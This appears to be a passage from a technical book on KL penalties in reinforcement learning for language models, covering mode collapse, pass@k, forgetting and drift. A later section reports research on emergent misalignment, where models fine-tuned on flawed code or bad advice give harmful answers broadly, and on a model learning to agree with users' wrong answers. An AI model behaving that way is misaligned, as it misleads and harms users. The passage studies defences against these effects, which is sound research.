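In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, the collapse from three sequences to one had no explanation in the objective. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, supply a mechanism. A policy samples its favourite answer most often, so it also reinforces that answer most often. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of two outcomes, and a₁ and a₂ their advantages, meaning reward minus the policy's average reward. In an idealised policy with one adjustable score per outcome and no penalty, gradient ascent gives

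d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂.

With equal rewards the advantages are equal, and the likelier outcome pulls ahead.

Suppose B and C are the only correct answers, with initial probabilities of 0.30 and 0.09. The tilted distribution keeps the odds of B to C at 3.3 to 1. Under the equation above, the odds reach 29 to 1 when the pass rate is 99% and about 90 to 1 when it is 99.9%. Their growth slows as the policy improves, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks toward zero. With equal rewards, the collapse is therefore slower than Sinha and colleagues' description of exponential growth suggests.

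The paper states that the result holds regardless of KL regularisation, but the objective in its theorem has no KL term. With an exact penalty, the odds would eventually return to 3.3 to 1, but this could take a long time. At a pass rate of 99% and β = 0.001, the reward still pushes the odds apart about 50 times as hard as the penalty pushes them together. The pull on C is also multiplied by C's probability, which is now small. And a real run samples a limited number of responses, so once C stops appearing, nothing brings it back. A weak penalty can therefore have no noticeable effect before training ends, even if the optimum it defines is varied.

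Sinha and colleagues' fix divides each reward by the share of the sampled group that reached the same outcome. They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark where each problem has a known, finite set of valid answers, and measured what fraction of those answers the trained model could find. Every run, including the baseline, had a KL penalty toward the pretrained model.

| | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
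|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| With rewards divided by frequency | 44% | 90% | 61% |

The penalty did not preserve much coverage in the baseline, though a larger β might have preserved more. The fix, like MARA, is designed to make equally rewarded outcomes equally probable, regardless of their probability under the reference policy. It would therefore also raise the probability of a rare exploit that earns the same reward.

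### What pass@k can reveal

Most measurements of diversity in reasoning models use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 20% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 20%, and its average pass@32 is 99.9%. If training makes it always solve the first problem and never solve the second, average pass@1 rises to 50% and average pass@32 falls to 50%.

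With a pass/fail reward, the exact optimum is a tilted distribution whose pass rate on every problem is at least as high as the reference's, so its pass@k cannot be lower for any k. A fall in pass@k on the training problems therefore shows that training did not reach this optimum. On new problems, a fall may also mean that the changes transferred badly.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, report pass@32 on six sets of mathematics problems. They compare the base model with the same model after Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. The last column adds their own method, replay, which stores one verified example of each distinct solution found during training and keeps training on all the stored examples equally.

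| | Base model | Dr. GRPO | Dr. GRPO with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.4% | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| AMC23 | 87.5% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 62.8% | 54.6% | 62.0% |
| Minerva | 47.4% | 49.1% | 54.0% |
| AIME24 | 36.7% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| AIME25 | 20.0% | 21.1% | 21.7% |

Dr. GRPO lowered pass@32 on four of the six sets, with large drops on two. Replay beat it on all six and also raised the average accuracy of single samples. MaxRL, an objective that gives more weight to successes when they are rare, avoided the loss on AMC23 without replay, reaching 85.0%.

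### How much diversity a stronger penalty buys

Pass@k depends on both variety and accuracy, and these mathematics tests count every route to the right answer as the same solution. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore built ModeBench, whose checker also identifies which solution a response contains. Its five kinds of task are graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, Python programs, algebra and planning a snack from a pantry. Their diversity score is the chance that two correct responses to the same problem contain different solutions.

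Training lowered this score for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three training methods and all five tasks. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After Dr. GRPO, the number was as low as 22.

They then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty toward its initial policy, at six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. The strongest penalty and replay compare as follows on two of the tasks:

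| | Diversity score | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pantry, β = 0.3 | 0.93 | 83% |
| Pantry, replay | 0.56 | 80% |
| Algebra, β = 0.3 | 0.10 | 21% |
| Algebra, replay | 0.04 | 82% |

On the pantry task, the penalty beat replay on both correctness and diversity. The initial policy had a diversity score of 0.91, so staying close to it preserved much of that diversity. On algebra, the strong penalty kept slightly more diversity, but the model could not solve most of the problems. On graph colouring, no β in the sweep matched replay on both correctness and diversity. Averaged over the three tasks where the initial policy was accurate enough to score, a penalty strong enough to match replay's diversity gave a lower pass@8 than replay.

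The Bayesian reading roughly predicts this, since the penalty can preserve only the variety already in the prior. But the result offers little support for the exploration reading. On average, replay improved both correctness and variety, while the penalty coefficient that preserved the most variety on algebra also kept the policy from learning.

A further comparison supports Sinha and colleagues' account of the dynamics. When d'Aliberti and colleagues replayed stored solutions in proportion to how often the policy had found them, the model produced about 0.3 fewer distinct solutions per problem over eight attempts than with equal replay, with no clear difference in pass@8. Sampling must still find each solution once before it can be replayed, and replay needs a rule for deciding when two answers are different. Such a rule is much harder to write for essays than for graph colourings.

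Sampling more from a collapsed policy does not recover the lost diversity. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 of the harder colouring problems eight times each, and all 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to a problem included only 1.16 different colourings on average. On many tasks, even 512 attempts per problem missed most of the valid solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues only sampled from this model, so the result does not show what part a KL penalty, or the lack of one, played in its training.

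## Whether the penalty preserves pretrained behaviour

Drift is change in a model's behaviour that developers did not intend the reward to cause. It takes at least three forms. A model can lose skills on other tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting or, when alignment training causes it, the alignment tax. It can keep its skills but change its style or language. Training on one narrow kind of prompt can also change its answers to completely different kinds of prompts. The KL penalty restrains some of these changes much more directly than others.

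### What the penalty measures

An on-prompt penalty averages KL over the training prompts only. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on mathematics problems can also change how it writes French. The penalty limits such changes only if keeping answers to the training prompts stable also keeps other answers stable. An off-prompt penalty measures KL on a separate set of prompts where the developer wants to preserve the model's behaviour.

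Even on the training prompts, the probability of a rare response can change a lot while the average KL stays small. Suppose the reference gives some dangerous instruction once in a million responses, and the trained policy gives it once in a thousand. The KL is only 0.006 nats, and at β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.0003. The penalty is also small when a rare behaviour disappears. If the reference adds a certain warning to 1% of its responses and the policy adds it to one in 100,000, the KL is 0.01 nats.

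The average KL can also stay low when the policy's behaviour changes greatly on rare prompts. Suppose one training prompt in 1,000 is in French. If the reference answers 99% of these in French and the policy answers 99% of them in English, the KL on those prompts is 4.5 nats, but this adds only 0.0045 nats to the average over all prompts.

The KL penalty is most sensitive to frequent changes in the wording of responses to the training prompts. It only indirectly limits the loss of skills and changes in behaviour on other prompts.

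### Language drift

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studied language drift before RLHF became common. It used a translation game in which networks pass a message in an intermediate language and are rewarded only for successful communication. Plain reinforcement learning made the messages repetitive. Adding the messages' log-probability under a language model to the reward reduced the drift somewhat, but it did not preserve their meaning and led to overuse of common grammatical words.

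The added term is the average log-probability under the reference, which is one of the two parts of the KL penalty. It leaves out the other part, entropy, which would discourage the overuse of common words. The entropy part would do less to protect meaning, since a fluent message can be likely under a language model and still be a wrong translation.

Other early methods limited drift through the training procedure. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) repeatedly copied the current model, trained the copy on the task, and then trained the original to imitate the copy's output. This reduced drift and improved task completion. Ackermann and colleagues describe elastic resets, a 2023 method that keeps a running average of the policy's weights. It periodically resets the policy to that average and the average to the initial model. This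 undoes some of the drift without adding a penalty to the objective.

### Raising β or mixing in pretraining data

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* tested whether a stronger penalty could prevent lost skills. InstructGPT's developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers and then trained it with PPO and a KL penalty, mostly on the kinds of prompts that customers send. Scores on several public benchmarks fell. A variant called PPO-ptx adds a term to the objective,

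γ E[log π(text)],

where the average runs over passages from the pretraining data. The model then has to keep predicting ordinary text while it learns from the reward. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt includes a few solved examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Fine-tuned on examples | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
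| DROP, reasoning about a passage | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, completing a description | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The developers then tried to restore the lost performance in a 1.3-billion-parameter model by raising β alone. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the default, SQuADv2 and DROP scores did not fully recover, and the reward dropped significantly. These runs used the pretrained GPT model as the reference, so skills lost in fine-tuning the reference do not explain the result. Setting γ to 20 or more restored both scores, and some of these values did so with little drop in reward.

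The penalty compared the models on the prompts used for PPO, while the extra term constrained the model being trained on a broad sample of other text. Mixing in that text doubled the training time.

### Does KL predict forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task's prompts, predicts how much a model forgets on other tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. Some models learned by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates given answers, and others by reinforcement learning (GRPO) with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting as the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. When the two methods reached similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had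 forgotten much less.

To test possible causes over hundreds of runs, the researchers built a small version of the problem. A network learned to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind, so many different policies could be perfectly accurate. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy in classifying pictures of clothing, which the network had learned beforehand. A quadratic curve in each measure explained the following shares of the variation in forgetting:

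| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34–0.58 |

The R² with forward KL was 0.71 for the language models. Lambert's book reports only the 0.96 figure, which makes the relationship look stronger than it was in those models.

Another experiment supports the view that KL is more than a by-product of the training method. For each digit, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the fully accurate distribution with the smallest KL from the original network's, and used it to generate labels for SFT. Networks trained on these labels forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning. SFT therefore does not have to cause severe forgetting if the labels are close enough to what the model would already output.

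Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why reinforcement learning stays close to the starting policy without a penalty. According to the theorem, policy gradient training with pass/fail rewards converges to the fully accurate policy with the smallest KL from the starting policy. If the network can represent every policy, this is the filtered model. But the proof treats training as a series of complete projections rather than small gradient steps. Small steps raise the probability of the likelier of two correct answers by a larger factor than the other's. In the previous section's example with B and C, this leaves the policy about 0.2 nats above the minimum KL when the pass rate reaches 99.9%.

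None of this tests the penalty itself, because the reinforcement learning runs on language models didn't include it. KL divergence can predict forgetting across training methods even if penalising it within one method does little to reduce forgetting.

### On-policy data or the explicit penalty

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). Then they measured the average drop on the other tasks, on competition mathematics and on two safety datasets. The table gives results for the larger models in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

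| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

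These GRPO runs used a β of 0.05. Setting β to zero gave similar gains and drops, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. The explicit penalty therefore cannot explain most of the difference between GRPO and SFT.

On-policy data, meaning responses from the current policy, better explains the low forgetting. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare each reward to the group, learned less than GRPO but caused almost as little forgetting. SFT on correct answers from the initial model caused severe forgetting, but SFT reached high accuracy with little or no forgetting when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. *RL's Razor* found the same pattern on chemistry questions, where imitating only the policy's own correct answers preserved other skills about as well as GRPO did.

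A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests why training on a policy's own samples can preserve existing knowledge. They represented a model as two bell curves, one for its existing knowledge and one for the behaviour it would use on the new task. Training on the policy's own samples moved the second curve toward the new target and left the first almost unchanged. Training on samples from the target also took probability away from the first curve. When they moved the target further away, training on the policy's own samples began to damage existing knowledge too.

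InstructGPT's drop in performance is consistent with that limit. Its PPO training also used the policy's own samples and a KL penalty, but its SQuADv2 score still fell by 14 points after the fine-tuning stage. Training on-policy with a penalty on the training prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its skills. The learned reward may have moved the policy further than Chen and colleagues' checkers did, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

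### Later replications and challenges

*Retaining by Doing* found a weaker link between KL and forgetting than *RL's Razor* did. Across all its models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52 (R² = 0.27). Pooling the tasks probably weakened the correlation, because KLs on Countdown were often more than ten times as large as on the other tasks. But pooling cannot explain why Llama 1B, trained only on MMLU, forgot less in the run with the higher KL. It lost 34.6 points on other tasks after learning from its own initial answers, at a forward KL of 39.3, but only 28.9 points after learning from a larger model's answers, at a KL of 48.4.

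Results from 2026 are also divided on whether a larger KL means more forgetting. *GFT* trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found that SFT had both the largest KL and the most forgetting, while GRPO stayed close to the original model and kept most of its earlier skills. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, the model trained by reinforcement learning retained more of its earlier skills and internal circuits than the SFT model, even though its outputs had a larger KL from the original. If that result holds more widely, the same amount of KL causes less forgetting under some training methods than under others.

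SFT does not always cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning strengthens every valid strategy the model already has, while SFT strengthens only those in the examples. If so, how much a model forgets under SFT depends on where the examples come from. After SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B, a smaller Qwen3 model forgot much less than a Gemma model did. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the Qwen3 model also scored higher than the models trained by reinforcement learning.

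*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) connects these results to data mixing by modelling the old and new behaviours as two bell curves. In this model, SFT on new data alone eventually reduces the weight of the old behaviour to zero. If a fraction λ of the training data is old, the old behaviour keeps exactly that share. Reverse KL toward a target that includes the old behaviour disturbs it only where the two curves overlap. This protection depends on the target, so it would not help if the reward favoured abandoning the old behaviour.

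### Unwanted generalisation from narrow training

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad code or bad legal, medical or security advice, and computed the penalty toward the original model only on this training data. The first two numeric columns give the share of misaligned answers to general questions, and the last two give the share for questions in the field the model was trained on.

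| Training data | General, no penalty | General, with penalty | In the field, no penalty | In the field, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

An on-prompt penalty can therefore have a large effect on other prompts. It reduced general misalignment by at least 90% in each case, and the narrow behaviour by 31% to 62%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. It found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's internal activations in similar directions on training and evaluation prompts, so a penalty that limits the shift on one set may also limit it on the other.

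The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues tested algebra problems with swapped operators, where a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning solved 30% to 38% of these problems, while fine-tuning with the penalty solved at most 1%. The correct answers are ones to which the reference policy assigns very low probability, so learning them incurs a large KL penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language that probably made up very little of the model's training data. In a small GRPO test on school mathematics, a β of 0.1 lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%.

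Adding a few examples of good behaviour worked better overall. Kaczér and colleagues picked examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, and left out refusals. With 5% extra data, general misalignment fell to between 0.3% and 1.5%, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour fully. They also cite earlier work in which misalignment returned after a little further training without the penalty.

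In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues instead used an off-prompt penalty. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and penalized KL divergence from the original model on about 300 prompts related to being helpful, honest and harmless. This gave a better trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned elsewhere than adding the same examples to the training data, which slightly reduced alignment.

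A reader found the gap surprising because, if the example answers came from the original model, a KL penalty should act much like adding more copies of those examples. One likely reason for the gap is that the penalty compares probabilities for every possible next token, while imitation uses only the token that appears in the example. The answers may also have come from another source, in which case imitating them would move the model away from its original behaviour.

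Off-prompt protection does not extend far beyond the subject of the protective data. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model also learned to agree with wrong answers. Only protective data about greatest common divisors prevented this on such problems. A developer therefore has to guess in advance where unwanted behaviour might appear.

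A penalty could also change over time. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one that starts strong and decays, to stop a model from picking up another model's traits through apparently unrelated data. The paper treats both the strength and the timing of the penalty as part of the trade-off between learning the task and suppressing the trait.

In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but differences in response length explained most of the effect. Similar side effects could account for part of what a defence appears to achieve, so experiments in this area need careful controls.

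### Whether staying close is desirable

The penalty discourages departures from the reference policy, whether they would remove its skills or its faults. InstructGPT's results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, show that preserving pretrained behaviour can reduce gains in truthfulness. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, PPO raised the share of truthful answers from 31% to 55%, but the share was only 30% when pretraining data was mixed in. The largest model kept most of the improvement, with 71% truthful answers with mixing and 76% without, compared with 28% for GPT-3.

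CrowS-Pairs measures bias by comparing the probabilities a model gives to stereotyped and non-stereotyped sentences. An unbiased model would score 1. The largest GPT-3 scored 0.41, PPO lowered this to 0.33, and PPO-ptx returned it to 0.41. Drift from the pretrained model therefore increased measured bias, and preventing that drift only restored GPT-3's original level.

A model can move far from its starting point without losing quality. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* updates the reference during DPO and similar training, and reports strong performance from models that moved far from where they started. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, trained 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics with references that exaggerated the original model's preferences. A smaller β gave higher and more stable accuracy. Relying on the reference alone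 was often unstable, partly because its most probable responses tend to be short. This is evidence against trusting a model's own probabilities as a measure of quality, but it is weak evidence about ordinary references or skills outside mathematics.

### What the readings predict

If the penalty only helps exploration, dropping it should not affect retention as long as training continues to find good responses. Chen and colleagues' comparison with β = 0 is mostly consistent with this. But exploration does not obviously explain Kaczér and colleagues' results. Their model imitated fixed answers and did no exploring, yet the penalty still prevented most of the general misalignment.

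If KL is a proxy for harm outside the network, that harm should grow with KL. *RL's Razor* provides the best support for this prediction. But the harm per nat of KL seems to depend on the training method, as it does with reward hacking. To set the penalty coefficient β, a developer would need to measure losses on tasks outside the training set.

Under the Bayesian interpretation, behaviour should change only where the reward supplies evidence. For a prompt with no reward, the objective is −β KL(π ‖ ρ), and its optimum is the reference at any positive β. The usual objective omits such prompts, so it does not enforce this part of the posterior. A developer who adopts this interpretation should add prompts with no reward, as Azarbal and colleagues did, and should choose a reference whose answers to them are worth keeping.
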